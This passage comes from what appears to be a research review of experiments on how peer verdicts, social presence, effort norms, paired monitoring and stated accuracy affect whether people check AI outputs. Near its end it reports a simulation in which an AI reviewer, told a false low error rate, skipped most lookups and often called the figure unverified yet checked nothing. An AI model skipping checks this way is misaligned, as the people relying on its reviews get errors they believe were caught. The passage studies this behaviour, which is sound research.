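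The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's answers, and three other groups also saw one peer's answer to each review. The peers were real workers who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues selected peers who often agreed with the AI for one group, peers who agreed about half the time for another, and peers who rarely agreed for the third.

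The last two columns of the table give the effects on acceptance as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the control group divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Peers shown | Peer agreed with AI | AI right when peer disagreed | Fall in over-reliance (*d*) | Rise in under-reliance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
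| Medium agreement | 51% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low agreement | 30% | 74% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

All three groups accepted fewer wrong answers than the control group but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effects were largest in the group with low-agreement peers, who were the least accurate and were right on only 42% of reviews. When these peers disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 74% of the time, almost the same as its overall 75%. Someone who knew this would have ignored them, but participants had no figures for the peers' accuracy.

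The effect of a second opinion on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so participants gained 0.25 × 12.0 = 3.0 points of overall accuracy from those and lost 0.75 × 6.1 = 4.6 points from the rest. If both effects stayed the same size, second opinions would raise accuracy only for an AI that is right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would lower it by about 5 points. An organisation might still accept that loss if missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

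Lu and colleagues also separated the reviews on which the peer agreed with the AI from those on which the peer disagreed. Their statistical model allows for differences between participants and between reviews. For a typical participant and review, it implies the following chances of accepting the AI's answer.

| | No peer shown | High-agreement peer agreed | High-agreement peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
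| AI right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

Disagreement made people warier of the AI whether or not it was right. Surprisingly, agreement did not reassure them. When the AI was wrong and the peer agreed with it, participants accepted its answer less often than if they had seen no peer at all. The drop from 87% to 83% is not statistically significant, but the other three are. The pattern was similar for the other two groups of peers. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the level of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's overall accuracy. If so, a few disagreements could have made them doubt the AI even on reviews where the peer agreed with it.

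This makes it hard to predict the effect of a label such as "9 of 10 reviewers accepted this answer". Even the high-agreement peers disagreed with the AI on almost one review in four. In an office where colleagues accept nearly everything, their agreement with the AI might reassure a reviewer more than it did these participants.

### Did participants look harder?

Decision time is the only outcome in this experiment that bears on checking. Participants who saw medium- or low-agreement peers took longer per review than the control group (*d* = 0.17 and 0.15), while those who saw high-agreement peers did not take significantly longer. Some of the extra time may have been spent reading the peer's answer, but the medium- and low-agreement groups were also slower than the high-agreement group (*d* = 0.10 and 0.09), which had a peer's answer to read too. Disagreement itself therefore seems to have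 slowed people a little, either because they looked at the review again or because they hesitated between two answers.

Participants can't have read much, because they spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each decision and a typical adult needs more than a minute to read a review of 280 to 300 words. Lu and colleagues think this pace is realistic for people who label data for pay, but expect people to take more time when the stakes are high.

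The significance tests also need a correction because they treat 8,560 decisions as independent, although 428 people made 20 decisions each. Someone who trusts the AI will tend to accept its answer on many reviews, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than 20 decisions by different people. The published p-values are therefore too small. An approximate correction is to divide the test statistic *F* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people.

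| Outcome | Decisions per person | Published *F* | Groups still differ at the 5% level if ρ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 5 | 17.27 | any value |
| Under-reliance | 15 | 13.84 | below about 0.3 |
| Decision time | about 19 | 12.06 | below about 0.2 |

The result for over-reliance still holds, although it is based on only five reviews. The result for decision time is the least certain because people differ a lot in how fast they work. ρ could therefore easily exceed 0.2, and the extra time might then be a chance difference between the groups. The model for individual reviews avoids this problem because it accounts for differences between people, and it still shows strong effects of disagreement on acceptance.

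### Second opinions from another AI, or on request

In their second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI. In both cases, the opinions came from the same two pools of human answers, one high-agreement and one low-agreement. The stated source did not significantly affect how often people accepted the main AI's answers, right or wrong. All four groups with a second opinion rejected more right answers than the control group. Accuracy fell significantly in the group that saw high-agreement opinions supposedly from an AI and in the group that saw low-agreement opinions supposedly from a worker.

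These participants apparently responded to the disagreement itself, not to the fact that it came from a person. That suggests informational rather than normative influence, but the peers were anonymous strangers whom participants had no reason to please. Normative influence might be stronger for the adviser in the grants office, who has to keep working with her colleagues.

The third experiment, with 336 people, showed the second opinion only when someone clicked a "Request" button. About a third of those who had the button clicked it at least once (34% in the high-agreement group and 39% in the low-agreement group). These people requested the second opinion slightly more often when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, for example, they requested it on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. The difference was not quite significant (p = .086).

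Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance rose, over-reliance did not change significantly, and accuracy stayed about the same. Lu and colleagues also matched each of the 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from a high-agreement peer with a similar member of the control group. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. The 44 people who had asked for a low-agreement peer's opinion also accepted fewer wrong answers than their matches, but rejected more right ones.

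The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because participants chose whether to ask for a second opinion. The matching accounted for characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test, but people who ask may also be more careful in ways that these do not capture. The clicks show that participants wanted another verdict, but not that they tested the AI's answer against the review.

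### When the AI has already influenced the peers

The peers in the film-review experiments had never seen the AI's answers, but coworkers usually have. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied peers who had seen the AI's answers, using health news headlines, half of them false. Most of the headlines were hard enough that only 50% to 60% of people judged them correctly on their own.

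Participants saw verdicts on each headline from three, five or seven earlier participants and from an "expert" the researchers had invented. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI's verdict, as had the earlier participants whose verdicts they were shown. The study recorded whether people judged each headline true or false and how willing they were to share it, but not whether they tried to check the claim.

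An AI that was always right raised accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations in an experiment with 201 people. The effect was 0.38 in a second experiment with 208 people, who believed the researchers had verified the experts' qualifications. A third experiment, with 373 people, used AIs that made mistakes. One that was right 80% of the time raised accuracy by only 0.10 standard deviations, and one that was right 55% of the time did not raise it. When the more accurate AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 0.41 standard deviations lower than in the control group, even though they could also see verdicts from an expert and several peers.

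The peers may have offered little protection against the AI's errors because the AI had misled them too. In the third experiment, the peer majority was less accurate when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was right. A reviewer who sees colleagues agree with an AI should consider that it may have influenced them, since an approval that only copies the AI's answer adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

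Participants may have given somewhat less weight to peers who agreed with the AI. In the statistical models from Lu and colleagues' study of headlines, a correct peer majority had 24% to 37% less influence on people's judgements when it matched the AI's verdict. However, the experimenters did not randomise whether the peers and the AI matched, so the difference might partly reflect which headlines they agreed on. Correct peer judgements also strongly predicted correct participant judgements, but this finding has the same problem because easy headlines make both more likely.

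### How much weight people give to each verdict

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people give human verdicts more weight than equally accurate AI verdicts. Sixty laypeople played an assistant physician and chose between two diseases based on a symptom and one to three earlier diagnoses by human or AI clinicians. The symptom pointed to the right disease two times in three, and each clinician was right just as often. The instructions stated that each clinician had independent information about the patient. Under Bayes' rule, the symptom and each diagnosis should therefore have doubled the odds of the disease they pointed to.

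Judging by their choices and stated confidence, participants treated a human clinician's diagnosis as doubling the odds, an AI clinician's as multiplying them by about 1.8, and their own symptom as multiplying them by about 2.7. When a clinician's diagnosis supported the symptom, participants followed the symptom 84% of the time if the clinician was human and 78% if it was an AI.

Zhong and colleagues interpret the small advantage for humans as normative influence, because the human diagnoses were no more accurate than the AI's. But the clinicians were fictional, so they could not approve or disapprove of anyone. Participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions stated, a possibility the researchers also discuss.

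A second study, with 50 people, varied the clinicians' stated accuracy from about 55% to 99%. Participants saw three clinicians of one kind and one of the other. They followed the majority about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone clinician and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate, so they did not just count votes. The advantage for human clinicians disappeared in this study.

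However, participants gave far too little weight to all the diagnoses. Three independent diagnoses, each 65% accurate, should multiply the odds by 6.4. Participants weighted them as if they multiplied the odds by only about 1.7, which is less than a single such diagnosis should. Zhong and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to combine several accuracy figures with a majority. If so, a screen that shows a reviewer both an acceptance count and accuracy rates may give her more information than she can use.

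Both studies measured choices and confidence. They could not measure checking, because the symptom and all the diagnoses were on the screen, so participants had nothing to look up.

### Agreement among several AIs

Reviewers may also see verdicts from other AIs instead of from people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. For each of 50 cases, they gave their own answer, read the AIs' answers and explanations, and gave a final answer.

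Final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The differences were larger between cases where all three AIs agreed and cases where they split two to one.

| Task | Switched to the AI majority: unanimous | Switched to the AI majority: split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split |
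|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity among the AIs made people more likely to switch answers. This helped when the AIs were right, but led people to abandon right answers when the AIs were wrong. On some tasks, even one dissenting AI reduced switching. With five AIs, the switching rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task when one dissented. Confidence generally rose after unanimous advice and fell after closely divided advice.

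Tsuchiya and Baba randomised the number of AIs but not whether they agreed. AIs tend to agree on easier cases, so some of the difference may come from how easy the cases were. In a further study, the researchers gave the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone, which did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Similarly, in the film-review experiments, it made little difference whether people thought a second opinion came from a worker or an AI.

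Participants also had to identify which features each AI had emphasised before they could continue, so the experiment could not show whether people skip the explanations, and so check less, when a panel is unanimous.

### How many others use the algorithm

In an older experiment, the social cue concerned others' use of the algorithm in general, not any particular answer. Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had people solve timed mazes and let them pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. Information about how others had adopted the algorithm affected people's decisions to adopt it more than information about its accuracy did. It also lowered cognitive load, as measured by participants' physiological responses.

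In this experiment, people who adopted the algorithm without any information about it were less engaged with the maze and performed worse. Those who adopted it after learning about others' use were more engaged and performed better, so lower cognitive load did not mean that people had stopped paying attention. *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) cites the experiment as evidence that people typically put in less mental effort when they receive advice, but the findings are more mixed than that.

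Alexander and colleagues came closer to measuring effort than most later studies, which record only answers. But a physiological response cannot show whether a participant was comparing the algorithm's suggestion with the maze or just concentrating on the next turn. Participants also decided whether to adopt the algorithm before seeing any of its help, whereas a reviewer already has an output and must decide whether to test it.

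### Judging first and seeing the cue afterwards

If the adviser records her own decision before she sees her colleagues' verdicts, she can't copy them, and they might also influence her less once she sees them. Bogert notes that people discount advice more when they see it after making their own estimate, because they anchor on that estimate.

None of the experiments above varied when people saw a peer's verdict. The closest evidence comes from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), which varied when people saw the AI's advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

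In one experiment, 86 people did part of the task with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. In another part, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They then changed their answer in 44% of these cases. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

| Mistake | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
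| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Answering first made people better at resisting wrong advice that they saw. But when they made the same mistake as the AI, nothing contradicted them, so they had no reason to look again. Wrong decisions that matched the AI's were therefore more common overall (2.8% instead of 2.1%). Total accuracy did not differ significantly. An office that alerted reviewers only when a colleague disagreed would have the same weakness, since errors that both people missed would not trigger an alert.

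In another of their experiments, 80 people could request the AI's answer, and did so on 27% of trials. Overall accuracy was again about the same as when the answer was always visible, because people followed the advice more when they had asked for it but missed good advice when they hadn't.

Researchers who want to know whether an agreement cue discourages checking should show it before participants examine the evidence. A cue shown afterwards can discourage that examination only if participants expect it, as they did in Dasaratha and He's experiment with coloured balls.

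### What final answers can reveal about checking

Over-reliance can fall even if nobody checks the AI's answers more carefully. In the film-review experiment, high-agreement peers disagreed with 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. If a participant never read the reviews, and accepted the AI's answer 30 percentage points less often only when one of these peers disagreed, her over-reliance would fall by 12.0 points and her under-reliance would rise by 5.3. The real changes among participants who saw these peers were 12.0 and 6.1 points, so their answers give little reason to think that the cue made anyone read more closely.

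This explanation fits the low-agreement group less well. Its peers disagreed with 73% of the AI's wrong answers and 69% of its right ones, so someone who only reacted to the peer would have become almost equally wary of both. But the effect on over-reliance was twice that on under-reliance (*d* = 0.44 against 0.22), so participants must have used some of their own judgement. Their final answers are consistent with two explanations. They may have read more after a disagreement, which would fit their slightly longer decision times, or the disagreement may have encouraged them to act on doubts they already had.

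Records of what people looked up could separate these explanations. Kokje and colleagues collected comparable records in an experiment with 77 people, who always saw the AI's answer and could press a key to see how similar the AI had rated the two faces. They pressed it on 20% of trials when the AI was wrong and 12% when it was right, so they seem to have had some sense of which answers needed checking. But the rating came from the same AI, so it was not independent evidence, and the experiment had no social cue.

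None of the experiments in this section both showed participants whether others agreed with the AI and counted how often participants checked its answer against independent evidence. No published experiment seems to have randomised peer-agreement cues, stakes and expertise together and measured their effect on checking.

A version of the film-review task could fill the first of these gaps. Experimenters could first show participants the AI's answer and a randomly assigned peer verdict, then let them open the hidden review one paragraph at a time. If participants opened fewer paragraphs after a peer agreed with the AI than when they saw no peer verdict, the cue would have reduced checking, even if their final answers were just as accurate.

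## Experiments on the presence and effort of others

Most experiments on peer verdicts recorded only which answers people accepted. Other researchers have measured checking or effort more directly, but mostly in tasks with no AI output to review. Their participants flagged news headlines for fact-checking, chose between easy and hard sums, monitored a simulated chemical plant or searched circuit boards for defects. How well their results apply to AI review depends on how closely each task resembles it.

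### Fact-checking in company

*Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) reports eight experiments on whether people check claims less when others seem to be around. Each had between 175 and 385 participants, according to *You're less apt to fact-check 'fake news' when it's on social media* (Mozes, 2017). In one experiment, participants judged 36 statements described as headlines from an American news outlet. They could answer "true" or "false", or flag the statement for later fact-checking. Half saw only their own username at the side of the screen, and the other half saw the usernames of 102 people who were supposedly logged on.

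People who saw the usernames flagged fewer statements, even though the usernames gave no information about what anyone thought of a headline. The drop averaged 35% across the experiments, according to Columbia Business School, where the researchers worked.

Jun and her colleagues considered three explanations. People might save effort because they expect someone else to check. They might follow a social norm of taking others at their word. Or they might feel safer in a crowd and so become less vigilant.

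Two results count against the first explanation. People flagged less even when they knew the others online were looking at different items, so nobody else could have caught a false headline for them. Columbia Business School's *Fake news finds fertile ground online* reports that they also flagged less when the researchers told them they would work and earn rewards independently. Flagging a headline also takes one click, just like marking it "true" or "false", so skipping it saves hardly any effort at the time.

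The researchers favour the explanation that crowds lower vigilance. To test it, they had some participants first do an exercise meant to make them vigilant. In the group setting, these participants flagged nearly twice as many statements as those who had not done it. Reminding people of their duties outside the task had a similar effect.

The prompt may have done more than cancel the effect of other people's presence. If that presence reduces flagging to 65% of the rate for people working alone, doubling the reduced rate would bring it to about 130%. A prompt that makes everybody more careful could be useful in an office, but it is weaker evidence that the presence of others reduces flagging by lowering vigilance.

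Accountability also removed the drop. Participants flagged 18% of statements when they knew the group would see their flags, compared with 11% when they believed their flags were anonymous. Mozes reports that the accountable group checked as much as people who thought they were alone. He quotes Johar's suggestion that people may feel others will take responsibility for checking, although Columbia Business School notes that the data contain no direct evidence of this.

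The experiments measured willingness to check separately from belief, which is rare. The presence of others did not change how true people thought the statements were, and partisans rated their own side's claims as truer whether or not others were present. But a flag is only a request for a check, so it does not show that anyone looked at evidence. People could also flag true headlines, so a higher flagging rate does not mean that they caught more false ones.

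Office reviewers might also check less if their software shows who else is online. In one of the experiments, displaying the statements in a simulated Facebook feed made people who were alone flag as few of them as people in a group did. However, professional reviewers often work under their own names, which makes them more like the accountable participants, whose checking did not drop.

### Like counts in a news game

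A count of other people's approvals is closer to an agreement cue than a list of usernames is. In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) studied such counts using Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. Over 19 months, about 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles. Half came from mainstream outlets and half from sources that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged as unreliable. The game showed each article with a random number of likes and shares, up to a million. Players could share the article, like it, press "Fact Check" or skip it.

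When the number was higher, players pressed "Fact Check" less often and liked or shared the article more often. The game chose the numbers at random, so differences between the articles cannot easily explain this.

For unreliable articles, the correlation between the number and the fact-checking rate was −0.97, which makes the influence on each player look far stronger than it was. Avram and colleagues sorted the articles into groups, each covering numbers about ten times as large as the group before, and correlated the groups' average rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between players and between articles. The researchers also used Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank orders, so it measures how consistently the averages fall but not how far.

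Suppose the fact-checking rate falls by one percentage point from each of seven equal-sized groups to the next, from 62% to 56%. The Spearman correlation between the groups and their average rates is −1, but the ordinary correlation between an article's group and whether a player fact-checks it is only −0.04.

A second analysis gives a better idea of the effect on individuals. Avram and colleagues calculated each player's fact-checking rate for unreliable articles with low, medium and high numbers, and compared the three levels with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which also uses ranks. Dividing the test statistic, 214, by the number of rates in the test gives roughly the share of the variation in rates that the level explains. If each of the 8,600 players contributed between one and three rates, that share is between 0.8% and 2.5%. It is small partly because players saw only about seven unreliable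 articles each on average, which makes their rates noisy.

The results for mainstream articles also show that the correlation is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the correlation was weaker (−0.62) but the test statistic was larger (576). The paper reports p < .001, but its formula for the groups produces at most seven, and with seven points a correlation of −0.62 would not be significant even at the 5% level. Either the calculation differed from its description or the p-value is wrong.

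A more serious problem for the study of checking is that players would have pressed the "Fact Check" button whether they rejected an article at a glance or wanted to investigate it. The instructions told them that pressing it signalled distrust, and they earned points for pressing it on unreliable articles. If a high number made articles seem more trustworthy, players would have pressed the button less even if they read just as carefully.

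The experiment in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* did not have this ambiguity. It gave participants who fact-checked a news item a "True" or "False" result, so they could ask for evidence without first expressing distrust.

Like counts also do not reliably change what people believe. In an experiment with about 7,800 participants in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, false headlines received an average reliability rating of 2.68 with many likes, 2.76 with few likes and 3.07 with no likes displayed. The difference between many and few likes was not significant. Explicit endorsements, however, made people more susceptible to misinformation. A label such as "9 of 10 reviewers accepted this answer" is arguably more like an endorsement than a like, since the reviewers were supposed to judge whether the answer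 was right.

The Fakey results suggest that people can respond to a popularity figure that contains no information. They are weaker evidence that the figure reduces checking, and players risked only points.

### The effort other people put in

Zohar and Inzlicht (2026), in *Effort Norms Encourage More Exertion but Not Less*, told people directly how hard others were working, which usernames and like counts don't reveal. They ran 12 studies with 1,957 participants, according to the abstract in Lewis (2026), *Inside the Mind*, a digest of new research.

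Participants repeatedly chose between an easy task and a hard one. In a typical version, the hard task was to add 3 to each digit of a number, and the easy one was to add 0, which meant repeating the digits. Before choosing, some participants learned that earlier participants had consistently picked the harder task. Others learned that earlier participants had usually picked the easier one, and a control group learned nothing about anyone else. The measure of effort was how often participants chose the harder task, and neither task involved finding errors.

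People who were told that earlier participants had worked hard chose the harder task significantly more often than the control group. People who were told that earlier participants had taken the easy option did not choose it more often. They also put in more effort than the control group, even though Zohar and Inzlicht tried to make low effort more acceptable by increasing its value and by making the earlier participants seem closer to the new ones.

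People generally avoid effort, so the control group may already have been choosing the easy task so often that a low-effort norm could hardly reduce effort further. That could explain why effort did not fall, but not why it rose. Perhaps any information about others' choices made people think about their own effort.

People may not notice this influence. In three of the seven studies that asked participants to explain their choices, those who had heard about hard-working predecessors cited conformity less often than the control group did. Asking reviewers whether an effort norm works might therefore give the wrong answer, so an office that wants to know should look at what they open.

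These results suggest that telling people who review AI outputs that "Most reviewers open the source before deciding" could make them check more, and that news of careless colleagues might reduce checking less than managers fear. The message probably has to describe the same kind of work, since hearing about people who had completed an unrelated task did not affect effort. For example, telling an adviser who checks deadlines how carefully the legal department reads contracts might have no effect.

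Information about others can also change how hard a task feels. In experiments by Yazdanpanah and colleagues with 111 people, which Lewis also includes, participants saw what they thought were ten other people's ratings before each stimulus or task. The researchers had set the ratings high or low at random. When the ratings suggested that a mental-rotation task was demanding, participants expected it to be more demanding and found it so. They also learned more from experiences that confirmed the ratings than from those that contradicted them. The researchers measured how the work felt, not how much of it people did. But a message about diligent colleagues, meant to encourage checking, could discourage some of it if the message also made opening sources seem tedious.

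One reason to follow a norm is to avoid regret. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people to imagine being a new consultant whose colleagues or manager usually used an AI tool, or usually asked a senior analyst. The consultant either followed this norm or broke it, and the client then complained about the work. Participants reported more regret when the consultant had broken the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference.

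The study measured regret, not acceptance or checking. It still suggests that reviewers might not want to skip a customary check because they would feel worse if an error got through. By the same reasoning, a reviewer would feel less regret in an office where nobody checks. Zohar and Inzlicht found no harm from low-effort norms, but their participants were doing sums, and their errors could not hurt anyone. A low-effort norm might matter more in an office where reviewers can use "everyone else accepted it" as an excuse.

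### Two people monitoring one system

Experiments in which two people check the same thing are the closest to AI review. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, operated a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another, such as "temperature high", and announced its planned response. Participants could verify a diagnosis by clicking on two raw readings, but the chamber disappeared if they did not start within five seconds. They also had two other tasks to do at the same time, so every check took time away from those.

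This task has the main features of reviewing an AI output, with a verdict on the screen and the evidence one click away. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to monitor the system alone. The other half each believed they shared the task with a partner at the next workstation. These participants knew that only the team's performance would count, and that if either partner checked a diagnosis, it would count as checked for both.

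| | Full checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Each person with a partner | 85 |
| Diagnoses checked by at least one partner | 125 |

Each person with a partner checked 25% less than a person working alone. The pairs covered slightly more diagnoses, but this difference was not significant. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit of having a second person.

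The partners also duplicated some of each other's work. Together they made about 169 full checks but covered only 125 diagnoses, so they must both have checked about 44 of them. A pair did roughly 50% more checking than one person working alone but covered only 11% more diagnoses. If partners had kept checking as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137.

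The search model predicts that two reviewers who each bear the full loss from an error will together check no more than one would alone. These partners cut back less than predicted, possibly because neither could see what the other had checked and so they could not divide the work.

People's own reports showed little sign of the difference. Those with partners knew they were not solely responsible for monitoring, but they did not report significantly lower motivation or think they had performed worse.

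The system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment could not measure whether people missed errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two further experiments that measured both checks and failures found. When people with a partner expected only the team's performance to count, they checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pair's combined performance was no better than one person's.

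Some participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. Pairs did better than individuals only when each partner expected this feedback. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an earlier experiment in which expecting individual feedback also reduced loafing.

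### Checking after someone else

In an office, the second reviewer often sees an output after the first has finished. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a 2022 study of this arrangement by Cymek and Manzey, in which people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person checked less and less often after finding that the first made almost no errors, and missed more of the defects the first had overlooked than people who worked alone did.

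The second person in this experiment could see how well the first was doing, which resembles an accuracy cue based on direct experience.

The 2023 experiment replaced the first person with a robot arm. Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which the researchers had marked defects supposedly found by the robot. The robot appeared to find every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then to miss five in the last quarter.

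The researchers blurred the images except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so they could record which parts of each board people uncovered. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the surface and took about the same time, so by these measures the robot did not reduce checking. The time per image fell from roughly 19 seconds at the start to 11 seconds at the end.

But people who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite earlier research in which people opened the information they needed to detect an automated system's error but still missed the error.

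If this is right, logs of time and clicks can leave out part of a cue's effect. That was not so in the *Counting the Bandages* simulation, where missing lookups accounted for every escaped error.

The evidence is not strong, however. The published p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. People also signed up for the two conditions through separate study listings, so the groups may have differed from the start.

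The rarity of unmarked defects in the robot group, rather than shared work, might also explain the result. For 240 images, that group saw no unmarked defects, while people working alone had 72 to find. People tend to overlook rare targets even when they work alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the solo group boards on which defects are as rare as unmarked defects were for the robot group.

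### Setting a standard or replacing a check

People worked harder in the experiments with sums when they heard about others' effort, but having a partner reduced effort in the chemical plant. The results may differ because hearing how hard others work sets a standard, while knowing that others are checking the same item makes one's own check seem unnecessary.

| What people knew about others | What happened | Does it fit? |
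|---|---|---|
| Others chose harder sums | People chose harder sums more often | Yes |
| Others chose easier sums | Effort did not fall, and rose | No, if standards work in both directions |
| A partner monitored the same system, and only the team's performance counted | Each person checked less | Yes |
| A partner monitored the same system, and people expected individual feedback | People checked about as much as those working alone | Only if personal credit matters |
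| Others online were judging the same headlines | People flagged fewer headlines | Yes |
| Others online were looking at different items | People flagged fewer headlines | No |
| A robot had already inspected the boards | Time and coverage stayed the same, but people found fewer defects | Only if attention fell |

The Fakey results are not in the table because a like does not show whether anyone checked the article, and use of the "Fact Check" button is not a clear enough measure of effort.

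The first half of the explanation must change to fit the low-effort result. People may treat others' effort as a minimum, so they don't take low effort by others as permission to do less. It remains unclear why their own effort should rise.

In the experiments with individual feedback, loafing disappeared when people expected to see their own results, even though a partner's check protected the plant just as well with or without that feedback. So the belief that the system was already safe was not the only reason people checked less. They probably also reasoned that nobody would notice the checks they had skipped. The same reasoning could explain why visible flags restored fact-checking.

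The headline experiments are harder to explain. If the presence of others reduces flagging even when they are looking at different items, their work cannot be replacing the reviewer's. Reduced vigilance in a crowd would explain the effect, but that is a third mechanism, and no experiment has shown that it affects reviewers who spend minutes rather than seconds on each output.

Dasaratha and He's participants spent more time when they expected a better-paid peer's answer. This result also fits only partly. It contradicts the idea that the peer's answer would replace their own work, but they may have assumed that better-paid peers had tried harder and treated that effort as a standard.

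None of these experiments compared the two kinds of message in the same task, so we can't use them to predict what the adviser in the grants office would do if she learned that nine colleagues had opened the notice for *this* draft. Knowing this would both set a standard for her and make her own check seem unnecessary.

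## Experiments that state or vary the AI's accuracy

A reviewer may also check less because of what she believes about the AI. A label such as "This system is 95% accurate" gives a rate for all of the system's outputs. A confidence figure, such as "70% likely to be right", refers to one output, so it can be low for a doubtful deadline even if the system is usually right. A reviewer who has handled the system's drafts for months also has her own idea of how often it is wrong, whatever the label shows.

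### Stating an overall accuracy rate

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way an AI arrives at its answers.) Participants estimated the chance that each person was over 21, saw an AI's answer of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right 76% of the time overall, and how often it was right for people over 21 and for people under 21. They told the rest nothing about its accuracy.

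Telling people the AI's accuracy made little difference. Both groups revised their estimates in much the same way, and in 79% of cases people changed nothing. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, up from 62% before the AI's advice, but they would have reached 76% by always following it. The accuracy figure could hardly have changed how much people checked, because it barely changed how accurate they thought the AI was. When the researchers asked afterwards, the group that had seen the figure of 76% put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the other group put it at 67%.

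The size of people's revisions also depended little on the AI's real accuracy. The AI answered "Over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21. If its errors are unrelated to the participant's own, this answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75, which would raise an estimate of 45% to 69%. Participants whose estimates were just below 50% raised them by only 8 points. Those who had been almost certain that the person was under 21 raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%, when it should have risen to about 7%. They may have taken the disagreement as a sign that they had made a careless mistake.

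A wider gap between stated rates did affect acceptance in an experiment on lie detection. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, described to some participants as 54% accurate and to others as 89% accurate. People followed the AI more when they were told it was 89% accurate. This can be consistent with the results for faces, because 54% is barely better than chance, while a stated 76% was not far from what people already assumed.

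Neither experiment measured checking. Participants had only the face or the account to judge from, and could not look anything up. Alexander and colleagues' maze experiment did not measure checking either. It concerned whether people adopted an algorithm, and accuracy information influenced them less than information about others' use of it.

*Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer that could look things up. When it was falsely told that the error rate was 3%, the reviewer checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and an error escaped in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, with errors still escaping in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. These results are not evidence about people. The experiment used one model, and its instructions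 stated the cost of each lookup and each escaped error.

### A confidence figure for each output

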